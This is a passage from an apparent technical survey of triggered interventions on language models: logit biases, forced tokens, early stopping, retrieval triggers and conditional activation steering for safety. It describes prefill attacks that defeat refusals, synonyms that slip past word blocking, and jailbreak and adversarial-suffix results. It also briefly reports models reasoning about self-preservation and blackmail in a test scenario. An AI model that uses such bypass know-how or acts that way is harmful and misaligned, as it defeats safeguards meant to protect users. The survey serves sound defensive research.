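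Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, looked at the supervisor's uncertainty instead. They started from MARA, in which the supervisor, a network of 4 million parameters, reads the main model's activations and accepts or rejects each proposed token. When it rejects a token, the system moves on to the next most likely candidate, which amounts to setting b to minus infinity for the rejected token. They found that the supervisor was close to guessing most of the time, with the entropy of its two-way decision near the maximum of log 2 in every domain.

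Their method, TUSA, consults the supervisor only when the product of two numbers is high:

R = (log 2 − H_supervisor) × rarity(v)

The first factor is the supervisor's confidence. The second is high for uncommon words, so that the system doesn't waste effort on words like "the" and "of". The threshold is a multiple of the average R over recent tokens, so it adapts to the text. However, the gate therefore responds to peaks relative to their surroundings and may open regularly in harmless passages.

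TUSA skipped about half of the supervisor's interventions, and the judge models preferred its responses to MARA's on most benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report a gain of up to 15.6 percentage points on safety benchmarks, but that figure combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which moved in opposite directions. For Mistral-7B v0.1 on SafeRLHF, the margin of wins over losses was +36.2 points for helpfulness and −5.5 for harmlessness. On BeaverTails, another safety benchmark, all three Mistral models did 10 to 20 points worse on harmlessness than under constant supervision, while Llama 3.1 did 12.6 points better. Skipping the uncertain interventions avoided much unnecessary interference, but it apparently also removed some useful protection from the Mistral models.

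### What a logit change leaves in place

These methods can change only the next token and do not alter the activations that caused the trigger to fire. The request is still in the context, and the stored keys and values still contain whatever the model computed about it. The intervention is therefore easy to reverse and unlikely to damage the model's fluency, but the model can still return to the same content using different tokens.

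When the action only suppresses certain words, softmax gives their probability to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, so a close synonym may gain the most. If "bomb" has a probability of 50%, "device" 30% and everything else 20%, then ruling out "bomb" raises "device" to 60%. A trigger that fires again at the next token can block the next attempt, but only if the developer has listed the right words.

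Promoting a refusal is more robust, because the chosen word becomes part of the context. After "Sorry", an apology is much more likely than instructions, although the model could still write "Sorry for the delay, here are the steps". SafeSwitch reduces this risk with a trained refusal head that also favours the words of an explanation. With the head always on, the four models complied with only 0.8% to 2.8% of SORRY-Bench requests, so harmful content evidently seldom returned within the same response. These results are for a strong change that lasts for the whole response. They don't show that a brief change over a few tokens would be enough, or that the harmful content wouldn't return if the user asked again.

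Nobody appears to have directly measured how often blocked content returns in different wording after a triggered logit change. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *Thought Branches*, which studies models that reason in text before acting. They removed a sentence from the reasoning, let the model write a new continuation, and repeated this whenever the same idea reappeared. An idea's resilience is the number of removals needed before it stops reappearing.

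Macar and colleagues tested sentence removal in a scenario where models could resort to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four removals. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them permanently had a larger effect on what the model finally did. As with a logit change, the words changed while the earlier context stayed the same. But the experiment replaced whole sentences and used no internal trigger, so its numbers can't be applied to systems like SafeSwitch.

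A direct and fairly simple test would be for the program to keep reading the signal after the logit change while a separate judge checks the rest of the response for the blocked content. Comparing the results with those for the same prompts without the change would show how often the content disappears, how often it only appears later, and whether the signal predicts its return.

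## Forcing tokens, inserting text and going back

However large a logit change is, the sampler still chooses the next token. As b grows without limit, the favoured token's probability approaches 1, and in the limit the effect is the same as if the program wrote the token itself. The program can also write a whole sentence, insert a document, end the model's reasoning, or delete the last few words and have the model try again.

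### What happens to the stored context

A forced token goes through the layers like any other token and adds its keys and values to the cache. A fixed phrase takes little time to add, because all its tokens are available in advance and the model can process them in one pass.

The model's input does not distinguish tokens the sampler drew from tokens the program wrote. Chat formats mark each speaker's turn with a header made of special tokens, and whatever follows the assistant's header counts as the assistant's text. The model is trained to continue text consistently, so it tends to continue from forced words as though it had generated them. However, the activations just before the forced token were predicting something else, and a later position could in principle detect the mismatch.

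Models often continue forced text in a way that is consistent with it. A safety system that forces "Sorry" relies on this tendency. Attackers exploit it by writing the start of a harmful answer themselves, which is known as a prefill attack. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a 25-token prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%.

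A program that adds a longer text at the end can keep the existing keys and values. If it inserts the text earlier, such as a retrieved document placed before the answer, it has to recompute everything after that point, because each position's activations depend on all the earlier text.

Deletion is the cleanest of these actions because no position attends to later ones, so cutting the store back to token j restores exactly the state the model was in after processing token j. But a model that always picks the most likely token would write the same words again unless something else changed, such as the logits or the activations. The user may also have already seen the deleted words.

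### Any-Depth Alignment: forcing a token to get a signal

In Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), the forced tokens produce the signal. Models learn to refuse mainly right after the assistant header that starts their turn. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting this header in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse there too.

At regular checkpoints, ADA adds the header to a temporary branch of the text, which reuses the stored keys and values. One version of ADA then generates up to 20 tokens on the branch. If they contain a refusal, ADA shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the branch and the original answer continues. The other version applies a linear probe to the activations at the header, without generating any tokens, and stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful.

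To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues sampled activations from 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations, every 25 tokens up to 500 tokens into each answer. Probes on the header tokens were over 99.5% accurate on validation data for all the model families. Probes on the last token of the answer were consistently worse. In Llama 3.1, as answers grew longer, harmful and harmless text became easier to separate at the header and harder to separate at the last answer token. Perhaps an ordinary token's activations mostly serve to predict the next word, while the header's activations contain the information relevant to whether to answer at all.

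The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B when the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests. Without protection, the model refused at most 1.3% of the time.

| Check | Harmful answers caught | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
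| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| ADA, generating on a branch | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| ADA, probe on the header | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The probe caught slightly more harmful answers than the better separate classifier and flagged far fewer harmless prompts. It also took about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of length, while a separate classifier needed nearly 500 for a response of 10,000 tokens. The probe reduced the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak prompt on Gemma from over 50% to 2%.

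The branching version needs no access to activations, so it also works on some closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time with a 100-token prefill, but with ADA it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. This version depends on how readily the model refuses, and it did worse on a DeepSeek model, where the probe still caught nearly everything.

These tests were fairly easy in one respect. All the long harmful answers came from a single GPT model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and 500 tokens of openly harmful text are easy to recognize. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the first checkpoint.

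### The features before "wait"

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and "wait" often marks a point where they reconsider their work. Forcing or blocking this word is an obvious way to control how long they reason. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (a 2025 paper) describes a test that replaced such verification words wherever they appeared. This reduced the number of tokens, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

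However, blocking "wait" removes useful corrections along with redundant checks, because models use the word for both. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, tracked the probability of the right answer through the reasoning and found that it often jumps suddenly. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new approach, while after it the model is usually rechecking an answer it has already reached. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph in correct solutions and 25.8% in incorrect ones.

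Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for the features that lead up to the word. They trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared between two models, on a DeepSeek reasoning model and the Llama model it was built from. To find which of its 32,768 features mattered, they estimated how much each one contributed to the probability M of "wait" at the token just before it:

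contribution of feature j ≈ f_j × (v_j · ∇M)

Here f_j is the feature's value, v_j is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and ∇M measures how M responds to small changes in that stream. They then examined the 50 features that raised M most and the 50 that lowered it most.

Turning up the promoting features often produced "WaitWait…", and turning them down made "Wait" disappear. The suppressing features had more varied effects. On a problem about three primes that add up to 100, steering individual features made the model return to its first approach, repeat "I don't know", or bring up an unrelated study about the US government. Several features made the model finish when steered in one direction and keep reasoning when steered in the other.

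Troitskii and colleagues also amplified four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of the solutions to 100 maths problems. Without steering, 81% of the solutions were correct.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Correct | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | suppresses | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | suppresses | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | suppresses | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | promotes | 61% | +45% |

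All four made the solutions longer, including the three that suppress "wait". A feature's effect on the next word is evidently a poor guide to its effect on the whole solution. With only 100 problems, the differences between 79% and 84% may be due to chance, but the drop to 61% is too large to dismiss.

A measure of confidence gives better control. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that about 87% of solutions from three models contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per solution. To find a confidence direction, the researchers forced a phrase asking for a rating from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then took the difference of means between high and low ratings. Adding this direction from a proposal partway through the reasoning onward reduced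 the number of later proposals by 4.2 and the length by about 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it added 4.8 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. They steered regardless of the model's current confidence, but the same direction could be used to trigger an intervention.

### Ending the reasoning early

Once the answer is settled, a program can force the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model will answer from its reasoning so far. Existing systems differ mainly in what they detect and when they check. The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) estimates whether an intermediate answer is correct, while the one in *TERMINATOR* (2026) detects whether the model has already produced its final answer, right or wrong. *LYNX* (2025) checks its internal trigger for stopping only when the model writes one of the text triggers "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively".

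In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested early stopping on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. To predict which of four options the model would finally choose, they used a probe with weighted pooling, because linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, which has harder science questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The program takes the probe's prediction as the answer, so it doesn't have to force any tokens, but this works only for multiple-choice questions.

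Savings depend heavily on the task. On many MMLU questions, the probe could predict R1's answer almost from the start, and the remaining text barely changed the prediction. On GPQA, the prediction improved gradually, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning.

A probe can also stop generation too early on unfamiliar problems. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trained a probe on maths problems and tested it on other tasks. It saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and 35% on GPQA. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

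Internal signals don't always beat simpler rules either. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compared a linear probe with a fixed token limit and with a rule that repeatedly asks the model for a provisional answer. On the MATH-500 problems, the probe saved 14.1% of the tokens, the fixed limit 13.7% and the provisional answers 25.2%. But when the comparison included the computation needed to reprocess the reasoning for each question, the provisional answers saved nothing, while the probe still saved 9.5% and the fixed limit 7.1%. The probe came out ahead because it needed little computation, even though its signal was weaker.

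### Inserting a check

*UPAIR* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) can either stop the reasoning or redirect it. It measures progress by how much the model's activations change from one reasoning step to the next. It combines this with an estimate of how uncertain the answer still is, made by a small second model that reads the reasoning.

If the answer is uncertain but the activations are still changing, UPAIR does nothing. If the activations have stopped changing and the answer is still uncertain, it treats the reasoning as stuck and either inserts a prompt to review the approach or changes the logits of words such as "wait". If the activations have stopped changing and the answer is certain, it may stop, but only once the model has closed its reasoning and the second model's preferred answer has stayed the same for several steps.

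Across three reasoning models and five benchmarks, UPAIR's test for stuck reasoning flagged 64.3% of the attempts that would have ended in a wrong answer and 5.4% of those that would have ended in a right one. About four fifths of its flags were correct. Yan and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 16.67 percentage points and token savings of up to 29.64%, though typical improvements are presumably smaller.

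Detecting an error helps only if the model can fix it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a small Qwen model's solution was wrong. Always asking the model to revise its solution lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%. A perfect trigger, which asked only when the solution was wrong, raised it to just 61%. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. UPAIR may do better because it intervenes before the solution is finished, and because training encourages reasoning models to revise their work.

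*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which work through a task in many steps. The method is meant to detect when an agent is repeating itself, drifting off the subject or stuck. In the probe version, a classifier reads layer 28 of Gemma 4 E4B, averaged over the last ten tokens, and the program checks the result after every second step. If the estimated probability of trouble exceeds 0.55, the program inserts guidance into the agent's context.

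The evidence for the companion is thin. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.840 in cross-validation, but on only 35 examples, which a language model had labelled. The main test had six tasks with three runs per condition, and Gemma judged its own work. Quality rose by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, but it rose by 2.04 on the liar paradox and fell by 0.82 on the ship of Theseus puzzle.

Khan and Khan conclude that the companion helps with open-ended tasks but not structured ones, and report the probe's average effect on structured tasks as zero. But their results for the two structured tasks are 0.00 and +0.73, which average about 0.37, so the probe data don't support their conclusion. The work is at most a feasibility study, which is how they describe it.

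### Going back and trying again

Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB) deletes text before it intervenes. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) argues that by the time a trigger detects a false statement, the words that led to it are already in the context.

FASB reads 24 attention heads, the separate units that move information between positions. Each has its own probe for truthfulness, and the signal p is the average estimated probability that the answer has gone wrong. If p exceeds a threshold β, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and steers those heads from there to the end of the answer, with strength

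r = α × p

A hard threshold determines whether to steer, and the signal determines how strongly. Regenerating ten tokens takes far less compute than restarting the answer.

The researchers used Llama 2 7B to test several versions on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

| Method | Score |
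|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Steering every answer throughout | 76.1 |
| Deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Deciding during the answer, without deletion | 62.1 |
| FASB, with deletion | 80.6 |
| FASB, with deletion and a fixed strength | 82.1 |

Without deletion, the triggered version did worse than no steering. TruthfulQA answers are usually short, so much of the answer may already be written when the trigger fires, and steering then pulls the rest away from it. Deletion may matter less in longer text, where ten tokens are a small part of the response.

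FASB scored higher, but its answers were less informative. The share of truthful answers rose from 66.8% to 93.9%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99.5% to 85.8%. Adjusting the strength to the signal didn't help on this measure, although it did on multiple-choice questions.

### Starting a search

When a model lacks a fact, going back won't supply it, but a program can search a collection of documents and insert what it finds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that irrelevant or conflicting documents add uncertainty of their own, so searching every time is sometimes harmful as well as wasteful. FLARE, an earlier system, searches when any token in a draft of the next sentence has a low probability. SeaKR uses the model's activations instead, and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists two other systems that do, CtrlA and UAR.

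Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SeaKR*, measured uncertainty by how much a model's internal states vary when it continues the same text several times. Before each reasoning step, SeaKR samples 20 continuations and takes the middle-layer activations at the end of each one. It puts the dot products of every pair of these vectors into a matrix and uses its determinant as the signal, after a small adjustment. With two vectors of length 1 at an angle φ, the unadjusted determinant is

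1 × 1 − cos φ × cos φ = sin² φ

The uncertainty score is 0 when the continuations' vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, so a high score means that the continuations differ internally. When the score is above a threshold, SeaKR removes the least certain words from its draft of the next step and uses the rest as a search query. It then inserts whichever of the top three results lowers the uncertainty most.

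With Llama 2 7B, SeaKR had an F1 score of 36.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. FLARE scored 21.3, and DRAGIN, another system that relies on token probabilities, scored 30.0. On HotpotQA, SeaKR scored 39.7, FLARE 22.1 and DRAGIN 34.2. The advantage largely disappeared on simpler questions from Natural Questions, where SeaKR scored 35.5 and FLARE 35.9. Yao and colleagues also found that choosing and using the documents well contributed more than deciding when to search. SeaKR's signal takes much more computation than a probe because each reading needs 20 continuations.

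Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose probes that need only one pass and distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A model may never have learned who coaches an obscure football club, in which case it should search. For Chelsea, it may have learned the names of several coaches, and more reasoning could help it pick the current one. So far they have tested only entropy-based triggers, not the probes. Those triggers beat both never searching and always searching.

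Other systems don't use internal signals. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) argues that a threshold on a model's confidence has no clear meaning, and instead searches when the names in a question or claim are rare, or never occur together, in the training data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, combine the model's stated confidence, how well the documents cover the names it mentions, and agreement between alternative continuations. Their system scored 71.2% F1 on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, with 1.8 searches per question, while searching at fixed intervals scored 65.4% with 3.4. The timing of searches evidently matters, and a system can choose it well without reading activations.

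### The cost of a wrong firing

A small logit change, unlike a forced token, still lets the model produce a different token. This makes a logit change unreliable against a determined jailbreak, but it also protects ordinary users from false alarms. Suppose that a trigger wrongly fires on 1% of harmless requests, and that the model would start its answer to them with "Sorry" only 0.1% of the time. Adding 4 to the logit for "Sorry", as in the earlier example, raises that to about 5%, so about 0.05% of all harmless requests would get an answer that starts with "Sorry" because of the trigger. Forcing the word would raise this to 1%, about 20 times as many.

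The other actions differ in how long their effects last. After a false alarm, FASB regenerates only ten tokens but keeps steering until the end of the answer. An unnecessary search takes time and may add misleading text that stays in the context. Stopping the reasoning too early can lose a correct answer, although a program that keeps the stored keys and values could resume from the same point. ADA's inserted header exists only on the branch, so a false alarm does harm only if the program acts on it.

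When the inserted words stay, their wording affects how easily the model can recover. Inserting "Sorry" commits the model to an apology, and inserting "That is wrong" commits it to claiming an error that may not exist. UPAIR's review prompt is a request to reconsider the approach, with no claim that anything is wrong, so a model whose approach was correct can confirm its working and continue.

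## Editing the activations instead of the scores

A program can change the model's input by forcing tokens or inserting text. It can also edit the activations in one or more layers when the trigger fires. The later layers then process the edited activations as if the model had produced them, which indirectly changes the next-token scores.

### How an edit reaches the next token

Suppose the program adds a vector v with strength α to the residual stream h after some layer. If the push is small, the logit of token i changes by about

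b_i ≈ α (v · ∇z_i)

where ∇z_i measures how that logit responds to small changes in h. After the last layer, ignoring a final rescaling step, ∇z_i is simply token i's row of the unembedding matrix, which never changes. Steering there is the same as a fixed logit bias on the whole vocabulary. In earlier layers, ∇z_i depends on the text so far. A refusal vector in a middle layer can therefore favour "Sorry" as the first word of an answer and "cannot" after "I", without anyone listing those words.

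Changing the logits gives more precise control over individual tokens, because it can rule out "bomb" entirely. Weakening a direction for explosives can make "bomb", its synonyms and the sentences that lead up to them less likely, but no value of α is guaranteed to prevent any of them.

An edit also lasts longer than a logit change, because it alters the stored keys and values even when the chosen token stays the same. If the trigger fires on ten tokens and then stops, every later token can still attend to those ten altered positions. To remove the edit completely, the program has to recompute them.

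Side effects are harder to avoid because a push along v also moves the vector along every direction that overlaps with v. If v and an unrelated feature's direction are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.1, a push of 20 shifts the reading on that feature by 2. This shift may have no effect on later layers or a large one.

The program can record exactly how a logit change affects each token's score with almost no work, because it has the scores from before and after. To see what an activation edit did, it must run the higher layers twice, with and without the edit. From the second edited token on, the two runs also need separate copies of the stored keys and values.

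### CAST: a condition vector and a behaviour vector

Earlier work showed that adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST to restrict refusals to chosen kinds of prompt. CAST uses a behaviour vector v, which produces the refusal, and a condition vector c, which determines whether to add v.

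To build the behaviour vector, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 openings typical of refusing or complying, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over each opening. For the condition vector, they used 4,050 harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless ones, and averaged the activations over the whole prompt. In each layer, they then subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component, the direction along which the examples vary most.

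That direction separates the two groups well only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation. In AXBENCH, a principal component detected concepts much less accurately than the difference of means, with an average AUROC of 0.652 against 0.942. That test used single tokens rather than averages over prompts, but it suggests that the difference of means could give CAST a better condition vector.

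To test the condition, the program projects h onto c and takes the cosine between h and its projection:

proj = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c
s = cos(h, proj) = |c · h| / (|c| |h|)

The right-hand side follows from substituting the projection into the definition of the cosine. Because of the absolute value, s measures how closely h lies along the line through c, but not which way h points along it. In practice, Lee and colleagues apply the tanh function to the projection first, which doesn't restore the sign. Harmful prompts may give higher or lower values of s than harmless ones, depending on the model and layer, so the rule can be either s > θ or s < θ.

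A search tries combinations of layer (normally in the first half of the network), threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the highest F1 on the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3 8B, the search selected s < 0.048 at layer 7. When this condition is met, the program adds the refusal vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. The researchers chose those layers and the vector's strength by hand. Thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition on another model, Zephyr.

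CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST steers at every token until the response ends. The check therefore adds no computation to later tokens, but it can't react to an answer that becomes harmful halfway through. The version of CAST in *GAPS* instead recomputes the gate at every token.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

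| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
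| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

On average, CAST increased refusals of harmful requests by 82% as much as constant steering did, and refusals of harmless requests by only 2% as much. It even worked on NeuralDaredevil, a model whose developers had deliberately removed its tendency to refuse.

However, the test was easy in some ways. Alpaca prompts, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, look nothing like harmful ones. The test had no harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the kind on which SafeSwitch raised the most false alarms. The harmful training prompts were also machine-written variations on SORRY-Bench questions, so they probably resembled the test prompts closely.

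The refusal counts are rough too. A response counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "harm", "illegal", "consequences" and "don't know". A response that complied with a harmful request but used the word "consequences" would therefore have counted as a refusal.

Conditions can also be narrower than "harmful". The researchers built condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice, and joined them with OR. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one category, which could keep a health assistant on its subject. The reversed rule also worked on subjects absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because the model refuses whatever doesn't resemble the permitted category. It worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer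 in meaning to the other categories. Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it removed refusals, but rules that removed refusals tended to interfere with rules that added them.

### GAPS: choosing which dimensions to change

Once CAST fires, it adds the whole vector v, which changes nearly every number in the residual stream. *GAPS*, from September 2026, selects which of these numbers, or dimensions, to change. It applies two gates to each dimension on top of an existing method such as CAST or DSAS.

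The separability gate excludes dimensions that carry little information about the behaviour. For each dimension, it measures how well the values separate desired from undesired examples, as an AUROC. With N examples of each kind, chance alone spreads the score of an uninformative dimension around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((2N + 1) / (12N²))

The gate keeps dimensions whose AUROC is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is about 0.015, so the AUROC must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. The program computes this gate once, before generation.

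The posterior gate acts at every token. It models a dimension's values in desired and undesired text as two bell curves, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the undesired curve. Suppose a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with the same spread. The gate then opens only when the value is above 1. A value of 0.3 already looks normal, so pushing it down further would probably do little for toxicity and might disturb something else. The complete edit to dimension d is

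h_d ← h_d + α g m_d v_d

where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and m_d is 1 if both dimension gates are open and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations. Each figure is the lowest found at any steering strength that kept perplexity within 5% of the unsteered model's and lowered the average probability of correct MMLU answers by no more than 3%.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
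|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST alone | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST, separability gate | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| CAST, posterior gate | 3.06 | 2.16 |
| CAST, both gates | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS alone | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS, separability gate | 2.06 | 3.18 |
| DSAS, posterior gate | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS, both gates | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Using both gates beat using neither in every case, presumably because changing fewer dimensions allows stronger steering within the same limits. The fall to 0.48% is much larger than the other gains, though. The researchers also chose each steering strength by the same toxicity score they report, which favours whichever method scored well by chance.

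The gains were smaller when the task was to make the model avoid a subject such as football or babies. On Gemma, the subject appeared in 65% as many continuations with CAST as without steering, and adding both gates reduced this to 49%. On Qwen, the figure fell only from 67% to 61%.

The posterior gate assumes that desired and undesired text are equally common. If only 1% of the text were undesired, Bayes' rule would require the undesired curve to be 99 times as high as the desired one before the gate opened. The paper suggests lowering the assumed share of undesired text when most traffic is harmless, but doesn't test this.

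### Steering toxicity features only where they activate

A single feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply both the signal that triggers an edit and the vector used to make it. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used this in *Breaking Bad Tokens* to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B less toxic. They ran a list of profane and insulting words through the SAEs, took the features that were active on the most words, and discarded any whose labels seemed irrelevant.

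They then compared three ways of steering. Constant steering changed every token. Per-input steering changed the whole sequence if any token in it activated a toxicity feature. Per-token steering changed only the tokens that did:

x_t ← x_t − α_f v_f if x_t · w_f > θ_f

Here x_t is the residual stream at token t, w_f is the feature's encoder vector and v_f is its decoder vector. The strength α_f ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 times the feature's maximum activation. The paper defines the threshold θ_f as 0.1 times that maximum. Raising the threshold to as much as 0.9 made no significant difference. This is odd if the threshold is a fraction of the maximum, because few tokens should activate the feature that strongly. A threshold in absolute units would fit the result better.

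The test used 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with continuations of up to 20 tokens. On GPT-2, strong constant steering brought the toxicity score close to zero, but at strengths of 1.5 and above almost all the text was incoherent. Both conditional methods preserved much more fluency but removed less toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity scores were 0.05 to 0.12 higher with per-token steering than with per-input steering.

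On Gemma, making the steering conditional mattered less. Constant steering reduced the score to 0.11 at the highest strength, and the conditional methods came close. Fluency mostly stayed the same under all three methods. The main exception was per-input steering at the highest strength in layer 20, which produced noticeably more incoherent text.

Per-token steering may have been weak on GPT-2 because of how the features were chosen. Running swear words through an SAE finds features that activate when the model reads those words, which Arad and colleagues call input features. They therefore trigger the intervention only after a toxic word has appeared, too late to affect that word.

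A wider SAE can also split one concept into several narrower features. Under constant steering on Gemma, toxicity was 0.062 higher with the best single features from an SAE with about 65,000 units than with those from an SAE with 16,000. Steering with the sum of the toxicity features' vectors reduced the gap to 0.01. A trigger that checks only one of these features would presumably miss cases for the same reason.

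With per-token steering, an instruction-tuned Gemma could still explain the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful, although it sometimes garbled the word itself. Goyal and colleagues ran standard benchmarks of general ability only for constant steering and for switching features off, and scores hardly changed. Since every prompt in the toxicity test was meant to provoke toxic output, the results don't show how often the conditional methods would intervene on ordinary text.

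### The refusal clamp

The trigger and the edit can also use different features, as in Goodfire's interface. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used this approach to stop Gemma-2-2B from answering questions about hazardous biology. They tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons.

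The program monitors ten SAE features, selected because they were often active on hazardous biology papers and rarely on harmless ones. If any of the ten exceeds 0.05, the program sets one other feature to −500. That feature's automatic label links it to refusal.

RMU, a comparison method, retrains the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations. In the table, "direct clamp" means setting the triggering features themselves to a negative value. The MMLU column covers four school and college subjects. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

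| Method | WMDP biology, % correct | MMLU subjects, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Direct clamp | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

The refusal clamp removed more hazardous knowledge than the other methods, but it also did the most damage to general performance, losing 12% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU. Since the clamp does nothing until it fires, most of that loss probably comes from false alarms, although errors in the SAE's reconstruction may have contributed. The researchers' combined measure multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy kept on MMLU by the share removed on WMDP. The refusal clamp scored 0.82 and RMU scored 0.81. The researchers chose each method's settings to maximize this measure, so the difference is too small to show that either method is better.

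The name "refusal clamp" is also misleading. If the label is right, a large negative value should make the model less likely to refuse. When the researchers searched for adversarial suffixes to attack the clamped model, it produced gibberish instead of refusals. The clamp apparently works by disrupting the computation, which lowers a multiple-choice score but would give a user nonsense rather than an explanation.

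### Dynamic guardrails: counting before clamping

A rule that fires on a single active token becomes more prone to false alarms as the input gets longer. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, instead calculate the share of tokens that activate at least one of the selected features:

ρ = (tokens with at least one selected feature active) / (all tokens)

If ρ exceeds a threshold τ, the program sets every selected feature to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The features are at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, so the program can count them over the whole prompt before the later layers run.

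To choose features, the researchers compute the ratio of each feature's average squared activation on hazardous text to that on harmless text. From the features with the highest ratios, they take the 20 most active on hazardous text. They set τ at the 95th percentile of ρ on Wikipedia passages, so by design about 5% of such passages trigger the clamp.

The results below cover only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options, so the original model scores 100%. Static clamping is an earlier SAE method that clamps a feature whenever it is active. MT-Bench measures conversation quality on a scale up to 10.

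| Method | WMDP biology, % correct | MMLU subjects, % correct | MT-Bench |
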